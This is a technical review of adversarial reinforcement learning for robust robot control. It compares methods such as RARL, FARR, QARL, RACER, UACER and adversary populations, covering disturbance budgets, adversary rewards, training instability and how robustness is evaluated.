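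A budget of 2 newtons covers the error for pushes of up to 6 newtons, but it also allows forces that no mass error would produce. The adversary can set the body moving while the motor is off, or make it accelerate backwards while the motor pushes forwards with 1 newton. It can also help the motor at one step and oppose it at the next, whereas a wrong mass keeps the ratio of $w$ to $u$ constant. Training against such forces may make the protagonist more cautious than any payload would require.

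An adversary that scales the motor's command represents this error better. Multiplying every command by two thirds has exactly the same effect on the body as raising its mass from 1 to 1.5 kilograms. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) scales commands this way, keeping the scaling fixed throughout an episode, to represent worn actuators or wrongly set gains. The method does not cover delayed commands, which change the timing of actions, or motors that reach their maximum output, which is a nonlinear limit. In a robot with many joints, scaling also does not exactly reproduce every mass error, since a heavier torso changes the load on each joint differently.

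Lee and Lee's single-pendulum results show how poorly the equivalence can work in practice. They varied the masses of the pole and the cart and recorded each method's average cost at its worst combination. The cost was 19.40 for ordinary training and 21.85 for RARL, whose adversary could apply up to 2.5 newtons to the pole. Domain randomization over the masses reduced it to 11.78. Its training ranges covered all the test masses, so the policy was trained directly on the mass errors. For most methods the hardest case was a pole at a quarter of its modelled mass. In the single-body example, reproducing an error of that size would require a fictitious force three times the motor's push.

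### Disturbances that take time to change

A limit on the size of each disturbance says nothing about how one step relates to the next. As Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, note, an adversary with only this limit can blow a strong wind to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. They added a second limit. For a disturbance $p_t$ at step $t$, the budget becomes

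$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \bar\epsilon .$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to a fifth of $\epsilon$, so the adversary needs ten steps to go from full strength in one direction to full strength in the opposite direction. If $\bar\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon$ or more, the second limit has no effect.

The extra limit can make attacks more damaging. Liang and colleagues tested an existing robust controller, WocaR-PPO, against adversaries that altered its observations under different values of $\bar\epsilon$. The damage was greatest at 0.02 and decreased as they relaxed the limit. A looser limit permits every attack that a tighter one permits, so the adversaries with more freedom must have missed more damaging attacks that were available to them. Liang and colleagues argue that the limit helps the adversary by narrowing its search, and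 that steady pressure in one direction is harder to balance against than alternating pushes. A policy may therefore survive an adversary with a very large set of options because the adversary searched poorly.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, applied the same idea to physical parameters. In the standard theory of robust decision-making, the adversary can choose the parameters afresh at each step. A pendulum could have a short, heavy rod at one moment and a long, light one at the next. Zouitine and colleagues instead let the parameter vector $\psi$ change by at most $L$ per step, as a rod might gradually wear or stretch:

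$$\lVert \psi_{t+1} - \psi_t \rVert \le L .$$

They rescaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and trained with $L = 0.001$, so crossing the whole range takes at least 1,000 steps. They added this limit to a version of RARL whose adversary changes parameters instead of applying forces, and to M2TD3, another method that trains for the worst case. The scores below are averages over five simulated bodies and ten training runs per method, scaled so that ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3 without the limit scores 1.

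| Training | Worst case, slowly changing parameters | Worst case, fixed parameters | Average, fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with rate limit | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| RARL with rate limit | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |

Without the rate limit, RARL did slightly worse than ordinary training in two of the three tests. With the limit, RARL did about as well as domain randomization in those two tests, and M2TD3 did much better than both. This fits Zouitine and colleagues' view that preparing for impossible jumps in the parameters makes a policy too conservative. The worst-case scores for fixed parameters vary too much between runs to rank the methods.

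A rate limit is only appropriate if real disturbances change slowly. It suits a wearing joint or a steady wind, but it excludes a sudden shove, a dropped load or a step onto ice. Some recent budgets are less realistic than they first appear. Xu and colleagues let the limit on change grow during an attack:

$$\bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha \lVert p_{t-1} \rVert .$$

The limit never decreases. For example, if the adversary always uses a full disturbance of size $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the limit exceeds $2\epsilon$ after about 20 steps, and from then on the adversary can reverse direction at once. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the maximum strength constant throughout an episode but acknowledges that this strength may vary in real use. None of these formulas determines which limits are realistic for a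 particular machine. Marquis and colleagues took the limits for their aircraft from flight data.

### Conditions in which no policy could succeed

A large budget can also let the adversary make the task impossible. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose adversary permanently blocks a critical hallway, so that the robot fails whatever it does. Designers can rule out one such case by hand, but this becomes impractical when the adversary controls layouts, objects and events at once.

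Their method, FARR, asks the designer for a single number $\lambda$, the lowest return that a well-adapted policy should be able to earn in use. A condition $\theta$ is feasible if some policy trained specifically for it can earn at least $\lambda$. With $U(\pi,\theta)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ under $\theta$, and $\pi^*_\theta$ for the best policy under that condition, the adversary tries to minimize

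$$U^\lambda(\pi,\theta) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } U(\pi^*_\theta, \theta) < \lambda, \\ U(\pi,\theta) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The penalty $C$ is larger than any return the protagonist can earn, so an infeasible condition is always the adversary's worst choice. Lanier and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the game in which the adversary can choose only feasible conditions. The designer does not need to know in advance which conditions are feasible.

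An earlier approach rewards the adversary for regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the protagonist's return:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta).$$

Regret also discourages impossible tasks, because the gap is zero when no policy can earn more than the protagonist does. But it favours conditions with much room for improvement over those in which the protagonist does worst. Suppose a walking robot faces three slopes:

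| Condition | Best possible return | Protagonist's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle slope | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Icy slope | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Vertical wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary zero-sum adversary would choose the wall, and a regret adversary would choose the gentle slope. With $\lambda = 20$, a FARR adversary would choose the icy slope, the hardest one a policy could still manage.

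Lanier and colleagues first compared the objectives in Lava World, a five-by-five grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary hides a goal, and the protagonist loses 1 point per step until it finds the goal or 20 steps have passed. Stepping into lava deducts 15 points and ends the episode, even if the goal is there. With $\lambda = -10$, only goals in lava are infeasible.

The ordinary zero-sum adversary learned to put every goal in lava. The protagonist responded by jumping into the lava immediately, since a fruitless search would lose it 20 points. Domain randomization taught it the same behaviour because most cells contain lava. The regret adversary placed most goals on the platform, but its mixture of locations did not prepare the protagonist for the hardest feasible ones. FARR gave the best worst-case return over feasible goals. This result depended on the training algorithm,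 which builds up a population of policies on each side. When the agents trained together without these populations, the FARR and regret protagonists cycled through nearly deterministic strategies and never did better than −9 in the worst feasible case.

Lanier and colleagues then used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. The adversary chose the shape of a probability distribution, and at every step the simulator sampled from it a horizontal force of up to 100 units to apply to the torso. The feasibility thresholds were −1000, 0 and 1000 for HalfCheetah, and 200, 400 and 600 for Hopper and Walker2D. To find which conditions were feasible for testing, they trained seven policies for each of 121 distributions.

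The ordinary zero-sum adversary consistently chose forces too strong for any policy to handle, and training failed. FARR produced policies that were robust across the feasible conditions at every threshold. Domain randomization and regret performed well only at some thresholds, such as 600 on Hopper for both methods and 1000 on HalfCheetah for regret.

The method requires a lot of computation because it trains a separate policy for each condition the adversary considers, to establish whether success is possible. If that policy trains badly, the algorithm may label a difficult but feasible condition infeasible and steer the adversary away from a real weakness. The test can also overstate what the protagonist could achieve, because the comparison policy trains for one known condition, whereas the protagonist has to handle all of them without being told which it faces. The penalty removes failures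 that no policy could avoid, but it does not favour the conditions a robot will meet most often, so the remaining failures may still be extremely unlikely.

### Rewarding more than a low score

The negative of the protagonist's reward can be a poor objective for the adversary, even when the adversary's inputs and budget are well chosen. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports three problems with this objective when training a simulated car. Some protagonists became too cautious, and others failed so often early in training that they never recovered. The adversary also tended to apply the maximum disturbance all the time, so the protagonist adapted to that one pattern and coped badly with others.

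The car drove on a straight three-lane road without other traffic and had to keep to its lane or move to another. The protagonist chose the acceleration, up to 3 metres per second squared in either direction, and a steering angle of up to 20 degrees. The adversary could alter each by up to 20 per cent of its maximum. Leaving the road counted as a collision, lost the protagonist 5 points and ended the episode.

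Ma and colleagues changed the adversary's reward from $-r_1$ to

$$r_2 = -r_1 + r_c ,$$

where $r_1$ is the protagonist's reward and $r_c$ is a bonus for restraint. The adversary receives 3 points per step if its change to the acceleration stays below the limit, and another 3 if its change to the steering does. The game is no longer zero-sum. While the protagonist is weak, small disturbances do about as much damage as large ones, so the bonus makes small ones more attractive. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to use stronger disturbances to do the same damage.

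With this bonus, the adversary has little incentive to cause a collision early in the episode. A car that drives well earns at most 3.5 points per step, so an adversary that collects the full bonus gains at least 2.5 points per step no matter how well the car drives. A collision ends the episode, so the adversary stops collecting these points. It may gain more by making the car drive badly without leaving the road. Ma and colleagues intended the adversary to cause failures with the smallest possible disturbance, but their reward does not clearly favour that.

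The researchers trained one policy without an adversary and four with one, covering each combination of two reward schemes and two training methods. The methods were RARL and neural fictitious self-play, in which each agent trains against an average of its opponent's past behaviour. They ran each policy 500 times in each test.

The policy trained with fictitious self-play and the bonus had no collisions under random disturbances from a heavy-tailed distribution, and the policy trained without an adversary was almost as safe. Ma and colleagues also trained a new adversary against each frozen policy. The policy trained without an adversary started with no collisions but deteriorated quickly as the new adversary improved, while the one trained with fictitious self-play and the bonus still had none.

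They also changed the car itself. One test limited how fast the steering could turn, as on a real test vehicle, and another varied the distance between the axles. In these tests, most of the adversarially trained policies were less safe and less efficient than the one trained without an adversary. Only fictitious self-play with the bonus improved safety, and it slightly reduced efficiency.

Even with no collisions in 500 trials, the true collision rate could still be about 0.6 per cent. With only one trained policy per combination, luck in training could also explain part of the difference. The bonus alone was not enough, since RARL with the same bonus did not match this result. The bonus also does not make the adversary favour probable disturbances, which would require a reward based on likelihood.

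Using the negative of the task reward as the adversary's reward has a further weakness when the task reward does not include safety. Xu and colleagues trained simulated robots that earn reward for moving fast and incur a separate safety cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit, then attacked the robots' observations in several ways. One policy, which controlled a rolling ball and had trained with random sensor noise, earned a reward of 1,120 at zero safety cost without an attack. An attack that maximized the change in the policy's actions lowered the reward to 1,060 and raised the safety cost to 27. An attack that maximized the safety cost raised it to 141 but also raised the reward to 1,244.

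The second attack made the ball both more dangerous and better at its task. An adversary that earns the negative of the task reward would avoid causing this failure, because the ball's better task performance would lower the adversary's score. To find such failures, a developer has to reward the adversary for the safety violation itself. A later section describes tests on a four-legged robot that compare adversary rewards directly.

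## Why training both agents together goes wrong, and the repairs

Training against an adversary with suitable inputs, a realistic budget and a well-chosen reward can still produce a bad protagonist. Each agent is part of the other's environment, so every update to one changes the problem the other is learning to solve. The two policies may cycle without converging. The adversary may improve so fast that the protagonist gets no useful practice. Even when training looks successful, the protagonist may have learned to withstand only the adversary it trained against.

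### Best responses that go in circles

Suppose a robot can lean left or right, and an adversary can push it left or right. The robot stays up if it leans against the push and falls if it leans the same way. It earns 1 point for staying up and loses 1 for falling:

| | Push left | Push right |
|---|---|---|
| Lean left | −1 | 1 |
| Lean right | 1 | −1 |

If the robot always leans left, the adversary's best response is to push left. The robot then does best to lean right, the adversary switches to pushing right, and the robot goes back to leaning left, so the cycle repeats forever. Each agent wins at the end of its own turn, so a developer who tested the robot only after the robot's turns would see a perfect score every time.

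At the equilibrium, each agent chooses left and right with equal probability. If the robot leans left with probability $p$, it earns $1-2p$ on average against a push to the left and $2p-1$ against a push to the right. The adversary picks the push that gives the robot less, so the robot earns $-|1-2p|$. The robot does best at $p = 1/2$, where it earns 0 and the adversary gains nothing by favouring one side. Taking small steps instead of full best responses does not solve the problem by itself. If both agents adjust their probabilities at the same time by gradient steps of size $\eta$, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $1+16\eta^2$ per step until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

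If the robot could also take a wide stance that earns 0.5 whichever way the push comes, robust training should find that policy, since its worst case is better than that of any mixture of leans. But best responses that start from a lean never reach the wide stance, because leaning the right way against a known push earns 1. If the adversary pushes left in half of all episodes and right in the other half, leaning earns 0 on average and the wide stance is the best response. The protagonist therefore needs to train against a mixture of adversaries. Fictitious self-play, which Ma and colleagues used for their simulated car, provides this mixture by averaging the opponent's past behaviour.

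The adversary's random choice has to last for a whole episode. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind from the north or south. A deterministic adversary always blows the same way in a given state, so the robot learns to brace against that wind and may become unstable when the wind stops. If the adversary picks a new direction at every step, the gusts cancel on average, and the robot never meets a strong, steady wind from an unpredictable side. Standard policy networks output either one action or a bell-shaped distribution around one action, so a single adversary of this kind cannot represent "north for the whole episode or south for the whole episode".

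### Divergence in a one-dimensional system

With continuous actions, alternating training can fail in worse ways than cycling. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the 2017 scheme to linear-quadratic systems, in which the state evolves linearly and the costs are quadratic. The Riccati equation solves these games exactly, so the correct answer is known. The paper also used exact gradients, so sampling error cannot explain any failure.

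In one of their examples, the state is a single number:

$$x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t - 0.45u_t - 0.15w_t .$$

Without control $u$ or disturbance $w$, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 per step. The protagonist tries to lower, and the adversary to raise, the sum of $x^2 + u^2 - 2.0736\,w^2$ over all steps. The last term is a price on disturbance, as in H-infinity control. The policies are $u = -Kx$ and $w = -Lx$, so each agent has only one number to learn. Together they multiply the state at each step by

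$$f = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L .$$

If $f$ is between −1 and 1, the state dies away. The total cost from a starting state of 1 is then

$$C(K,L) = \frac{1 + K^2 - 2.0736\,L^2}{1 - f^2} .$$

The equilibrium is at $K = -5.50$ and $L = 0.88$, where $f$ is 0.36.

Suppose the protagonist starts at $K = -4.6$, a reasonable choice that multiplies the state by 0.63 each step when there is no disturbance. The adversary then trains, starting from $L = 0$. As $L$ approaches 2.47, $f$ approaches 1 and the denominator approaches zero, while the numerator is still about 9.5. The cost grows without limit, so the adversary has no best response, and its updates push the system into the unstable region.

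Training can also fail from a better start, such as $K = -6.6$, where the adversary does have a best response, $L = -2.56$. If the adversary is then frozen while the protagonist trains, $K$ rises towards −2.92, where $f$ again reaches 1. This time the numerator is about −4, so the cost falls without limit. The frozen adversary pushes in proportion to the state and is penalized for every push, so the protagonist can lower its own cost by letting the state grow. Zhang and colleagues found that even tiny steps end in instability if the protagonist trains for long enough against the frozen adversary.

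Their repair has two conditions. The first concerns the starting policy, which must limit how strongly disturbances affect the cost. For this system, the condition works out as

$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{2.0736}} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1 - |2.7 + 0.45K|} < 1 .$$

The left side is a gain of the kind used in H-infinity control. It is 1.33 at $K=-4.6$ and 0.95 at $K=-6.6$, so only the second policy qualifies.

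The second condition concerns the updates. The adversary trains all the way to its best response, then the protagonist takes one small step, and the adversary trains again. The step size must satisfy

$$\eta \le \frac{1}{2\,\lVert R^u + B^\top \tilde P B \rVert},$$

where $R^u$ is the price of control, $B$ is the effect of control on the state, and $\tilde P$ measures the cost of a given state under the worst disturbance. From $K=-6.6$, the limit is about 0.018. Under both conditions, Zhang and colleagues prove that the protagonist converges to the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ steps, and that every intermediate policy also satisfies the gain condition. If the starting policy does not qualify, a developer can first adjust it to reduce the gain. After this adjustment, the run from $K=-4.6$ converged, even with the agents taking single steps in turn.

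No such proof exists for neural networks controlling a walking robot. The failures above also depend on a game that penalizes disturbances without capping them, whereas Pinto and colleagues capped the force in 2017. However, the example shows that alternating updates can diverge even when each agent has only one parameter and the gradients are known exactly. A controller that is stable without disturbance is also not necessarily a safe starting point.

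### An adversary that outpaces the protagonist

Knocking a robot over is usually easier than keeping it upright, and Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* about all systems that are sensitive to disturbances or hard to stabilize. They warn that an adversary that is too strong biases the data and can make the final policy less robust.

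A protagonist learns by comparing actions that turned out well with actions that turned out badly. If it falls within ten steps whatever it does, all its actions look equally bad and it can't tell which to favour. An adversary that is too strong therefore makes successes too rare to learn from, just as ordinary training makes failures too rare. Wu and colleagues, in the 2026 paper that retested RARL with fresh adversaries, plotted 50,000 randomly chosen training steps from a simulated walker. Under standard adversarial training, the walker's states were widely scattered and skewed towards a low, tilted torso and almost no forward speed.

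Training can also end with the adversary dominating the protagonist. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes controllers that steer turbines to increase a wind farm's total power while an adversary falsifies their sensor readings. Under self-play, one of the training schemes, the adversary appeared to dominate by the end.

### Holding the adversary back

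One remedy is to start with a weak adversary and strengthen it gradually. QARL, which Reddi and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by varying how consistently the adversary picks its most harmful action. The idea comes from quantal response, a model of imperfect decision-making in economics. In its standard form, an adversary that expects harm $H(s,w)$ from disturbance $w$ chooses it with probability

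$$\nu(w \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{H(s,w)}{\tau}\right).$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the adversary's choices are. If one of two pushes does 1 point more harm than the other, the adversary picks it 52.5 per cent of the time at a temperature of 10, 73 per cent at 1 and almost always at 0.1. QARL draws the temperature from a gamma distribution and gradually shifts that distribution, with a minimum score for the protagonist limiting how fast it shifts. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested QARL with a mean temperature that falls from 0.05 to 0.001.

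In those tests, QARL's policies scored slightly lower than RARL's against fresh adversaries on a running task for a two-legged walker, and slightly higher on one for the cheetah. Both methods' results varied widely between runs. Researchers promoting a rival method ran this comparison, so it may not show QARL at its best.

A second approach changes the adversary's objective for the whole of training. Lee and Lee divide the protagonist's expected cost by the expected squared size of the disturbances:

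$$J = \frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k\rVert^2\right]} .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, unlike in the gain condition of H-infinity control. The protagonist tries to lower this ratio and the adversary to raise it. Taking logarithms gives the direction in which the adversary changes its parameters $\phi$:

$$\nabla_\phi \ln J = \frac{\nabla_\phi J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla_\phi J_2}{J_2} .$$

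A larger disturbance helps the adversary only if the cost rises by a greater percentage than the squared disturbance. For example, increasing all forces by 10 per cent raises their squares by 21 per cent, so the adversary gains only if the cost rises by more than 21 per cent. The protagonist's direction of improvement doesn't change. Unlike an H-infinity penalty, the ratio of cost to squared disturbance has no weight for the designer to choose.

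The unmodified ratio, however, would reward an adversary for doing almost nothing. The cost is positive even without disturbance, so the ratio grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks to zero. Lee and Lee add 1 to both denominators in the update, which removes this incentive and prevents division by very small numbers.

Each method produced 20 policies, which were tested under constant sideways forces. On the double pendulum, policies trained with the ratio never fell at forces of up to 2 newtons. At 4 newtons they fell in 8 per cent of episodes, while policies from the other methods in the main comparison fell in 54 to 100 per cent. At 6 newtons, above the adversary's training limit of 5, policies trained with the ratio fell in 78 per cent of episodes and the others in 87 to 100 per cent.

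Lee and Lee also trained policies under random forces on the same part of the body. This helped considerably, but the average cost at 2 newtons was still 2.54, compared with 0.62 for the ratio. On the single pendulum, the ratio had no clear advantage over RARL. Its average cost was 1.91 without disturbance and 34.1 at 6 newtons, compared with 0.59 and 28.5 for RARL, though these differences are within the variation between runs. Lee and Lee suggest that the ratio helps most where an unrestrained adversary would cause falls that the controller cannot recover from.

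RACER, the method that Wu and colleagues proposed alongside their 2026 retest, makes attacks less rewarding when the protagonist is already in trouble. The adversary receives

$$r_a = -\bigl(r_p + R(s)\bigr), \qquad R(s) = \sum_i \beta_i R_i(s_i),$$

where $r_p$ is the protagonist's reward and each $R_i$ measures how far one part of the state has crossed a danger threshold. For the walker, these terms measure how far the torso is below a height of 1.2, how far it is from upright and how much the speed exceeds 2. The algorithm learns the weights $\beta_i$ during training. Suppose all the weights are 1 and a push makes the robot totter, lowering its reward by 0.5 and raising its risk by 0.6. The ordinary adversary would gain 0.5 from this push, but the RACER adversary loses 0.1.

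On the walker's running task, reducing attacks in risky states gave higher returns than ignoring the risk, and intensifying them there destabilized training. Against fresh adversaries, RACER averaged 300 on this task, compared with 254 for QARL. On the hopper's standing task, it averaged 190 compared with 145, but both results had a spread of about 190, so five runs give almost no evidence about which is better.

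### Steadier estimates of value

RACER and UACER also change the critics that predict returns, which are separate from the safety critics. Both methods use soft actor-critic, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions because learned predictions tend to be too high. Under attack, the two predictions may differ widely, and always using the lower one then underestimates good actions and discourages the protagonist from trying them.

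RACER keeps the minimum but penalizes disagreement between the two predictions $q_0$ and $q_1$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}\right],$$

where $S$ is the average size of the predictions and $\delta$ is a small constant. The weight on this penalty needs tuning. A weight of 0.0001 gave the highest average on all four tasks, but 0.001 gave a lower average than no penalty on all four, although most of these differences are smaller than the spread between runs.

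UACER drops the minimum altogether. It trains five critics for each agent and adds a bonus for disagreement to their mean prediction:

$$Q_E = \mu_Q + \beta(n)\,\sigma_Q, \qquad \beta(n) = 0.85\,e^{-3n/N} + 0.15 .$$

Here $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five predictions, and $n$ is the current iteration out of $N$. If the critics predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.58. The combined estimate is 11.58 at the start of training, 10.54 halfway through and 10.30 at the end. The protagonist therefore favours actions for which the critics' predictions differ early in training, and relies more on the average later.

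UACER's advantage was largest on the hardest tasks. On a cart-pole task in which the pole starts hanging down and rewards are sparse, it averaged 335 against fresh adversaries, while QARL averaged 111 and varied enormously from run to run. On a hopping task, UACER averaged 97, and no other method exceeded 16. Its training was also steadier on three of the four tasks. On the cheetah task, however, its average drop between successive tests was 7.7 per cent, compared with 6.9 for RARL and 4.5 for training without an adversary.

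| Method, attacked by a fresh adversary | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 268.1 ± 52.0 |
| QARL | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 292.9 ± 42.1 |
| RACER | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 310.1 ± 27.0 |
| UACER | 342.0 ± 8.5 | 312.6 ± 30.4 |

The same research group developed RACER and UACER, and the two papers give identical figures for RARL and QARL. However, one paper labels the ± values as standard errors and the other as standard deviations, so one label must be wrong. With five runs, the implied spread is more than twice as large if the values are standard errors. RACER is the newer method, but it scored lower than UACER on the walker, and the RACER paper does not compare the two.

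It is unclear how far UACER repairs problems specific to adversarial training. Wu and colleagues removed the five critics and the disagreement bonus in separate tests, and removing the bonus hurt performance more. But they did not try the five critics and the bonus without an adversary, where better exploration might help just as much. Their convergence proof adds little evidence, because it assumes that each critic's predictions are already correct on average.

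### Training against more than one adversary

Vinitsky and colleagues showed that a protagonist can beat its own adversary and still be fragile. They trained several protagonist–adversary pairs from different random seeds, then swapped the adversaries. The protagonists scored well against the adversaries they had trained with and very badly against those from any other seed, so their high reported training returns reflected a solution to one opponent. The swapped adversaries used the same inputs and budget, so the protagonists were supposed to withstand their attacks.

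Each of these adversaries had learned to attack one protagonist, but its disturbances also defeated others. At least some of the attacks therefore exploited a weakness that the protagonists shared, rather than a quirk of one policy.

Vinitsky and colleagues' repair is to train one protagonist against a population. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws one of $n$ adversaries at random, and only that adversary learns from the episode:

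$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\theta,\phi_i).$$

Here $R(\theta,\phi_i)$ is the return of protagonist $\theta$ against adversary $\phi_i$. If the protagonist adapts too closely to one adversary, another can gain by attacking differently. In the wind example, some adversaries can apply wind from the north and others from the south, so the robot has to prepare for both.

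Protagonists trained against three adversaries generally still performed well after the swap. Averaging could explain part of this, because each of their scores is a mean over three adversaries, and two weak ones could hide a damaging one. The adversaries may also have been weaker, since each had less practice. Vinitsky and colleagues raise this second possibility and point to their tests with altered friction, which had no adversary. The table gives the average return over eight such tests and ten training runs. The ant is a four-legged body.

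| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against three adversaries gave better results than training against one on every robot body, though the gain on the ant was only 2 per cent. On the hopper, performance rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined. Total training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population received less of it.

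Domain randomization scored highest on two bodies but did badly on HalfCheetah, where the policy had specialized in low friction, which lowered its average performance. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. Adversary populations don't need a hand-picked range, but they still depend on the adversary's inputs and budget.

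Averaging over the population gives a feeble adversary as much influence as a dangerous one. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, train the protagonist only against the worst $k$ of $m$ adversaries:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{worst }k} R(\theta,\phi_i).$$

Dong and colleagues used ten adversaries and, at each iteration, updated only the three that left the protagonist with the lowest returns. They argue that averaging over three also makes the protagonist focus less on a single unlikely scenario.

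A herd helps because real adversaries search imperfectly and get stuck in different local optima. If they searched perfectly, ten adversaries facing a fixed protagonist would all find equally damaging attacks, and the average over the worst three would equal the result against one. Dong and colleagues prove a version of this equivalence for $k=1$, where the herd has the same optimum as a single adversary.

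After training, they froze each policy and trained fresh adversaries against it. The scores are normalized returns against the worst adversary:

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| RARL | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Population of ten, averaged | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Herd, worst three of ten | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

On Walker2d, training against one adversary, or against a population with equal weights, gave no protection from a new adversary, while the herd roughly doubled the score. But when Dong and colleagues replaced TRPO with proximal policy optimization, another standard algorithm, the herd did no better than RARL on the hopper, scoring 0.87 to RARL's 0.88.

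They also tried updating all ten adversaries at every iteration. On the hopper, the only body in this test, the resulting policy scored 0.63 against a new adversary. It also performed badly against the worst of the ten it had trained with. A protagonist can therefore fail against adversaries from its own training as well as new ones, and an average over the group may not reveal it. Developers who keep past adversaries for later safety training have the same reason to check each one separately.

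### The price of the repairs

Some of the repairs require extra computation. UACER updates five critics for each agent, though the updates can run in parallel. The herding algorithm has to test all ten adversaries twice per iteration to find the worst three. Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof requires retraining the adversary to its best response before every step of the protagonist, which would take too much computation for most robots.

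A less visible drawback is that a restrained adversary stops looking for the worst case. Suppose a robot can recover from one shove but falls if a second arrives while it is tottering. The RACER adversary loses reward for making the robot fall, so it may never try the second shove. This may be good for training, because the robot gets to practise recovering. But the absence of falls is then weak evidence of robustness, because the adversary was trained to avoid causing them.

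The ratio objective has a similar effect, since the adversary may avoid a disturbance that causes a fall if a smaller one raises the cost more relative to its size. Lee and Lee state that their ratio gives no formal robustness guarantee because, unlike the H-infinity gain, it reflects only one learned adversary's disturbances. A curriculum like QARL's restricts the adversary less by the end of training, when it approaches full strength. But the adversary still trains against a protagonist that keeps changing, so it may not have found the best attack on the final policy.

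The limit on the adversary's force can also restrain it in a way that is easy to miss. The UACER and RACER experiments cap this force to prevent the protagonist from collapsing. The cap is 1.0 for the walking, hopping and running bodies but only 0.005 for the pole on a cart. A high score on the pole task therefore shows robustness only to tiny forces, and a larger force might defeat every method in the comparison.

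The protagonist can learn from the failures that a restrained adversary finds during training, but those failures generally don't establish a bound on how badly it could do. Estimating its worst-case performance requires training a separate adversary, without the restraint, against the finished policy.

### Parameter sweeps and fresh adversaries

The papers differ in how they test their repairs, which makes their claims of robustness hard to compare:

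| Study | Sweep without a learned adversary | Adversaries from other runs | Fresh adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Mass and friction | Yes | No |
| Lee and Lee | Constant force and masses | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues (UACER) | Physical parameters | No | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues (RACER) | Physical parameters | No | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues | Mass and friction | Hopper only | Yes, repeated with ten seeds |

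A sweep measures how well the policy copes with conditions the tester has listed. It can be easy to run and repeatable, but averaging the results may hide failures. On the hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues' three-adversary policies averaged almost the same as domain randomization over the eight friction tests. In five tests they scored about 2,200, compared with about 1,600 for domain randomization. In the other three they scored about 600, little better than policies trained without an adversary, while domain randomization scored about 1,700.

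Adversaries from other runs are a harder test, but they learned to attack a different policy. The wind-farm study tested its controllers against adversaries from every training method. In four of the adversarial cases, one controller that excelled with accurate sensors produced little more power than turbines with no steering. A fresh adversary can also exploit flaws found only in the policy under test, so of these tests it comes closest to measuring exploitability.

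A fresh adversary can also miss an existing weakness, so a policy may score high only because the search was poor. Repeating the search from several seeds and keeping the policy's lowest score reduces this risk. Attacking a policy trained without an adversary helps show whether the search is poor. Dong and colleagues did both, but the UACER and RACER papers omit the second check.

Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the same ambiguity affects the choice of training settings. The return against the training adversary depends on both agents, so a high return may mean a strong protagonist or a weak adversary. They therefore chose their settings by performance across a range of masses and frictions, and kept a separate set of friction tests for the final comparison.

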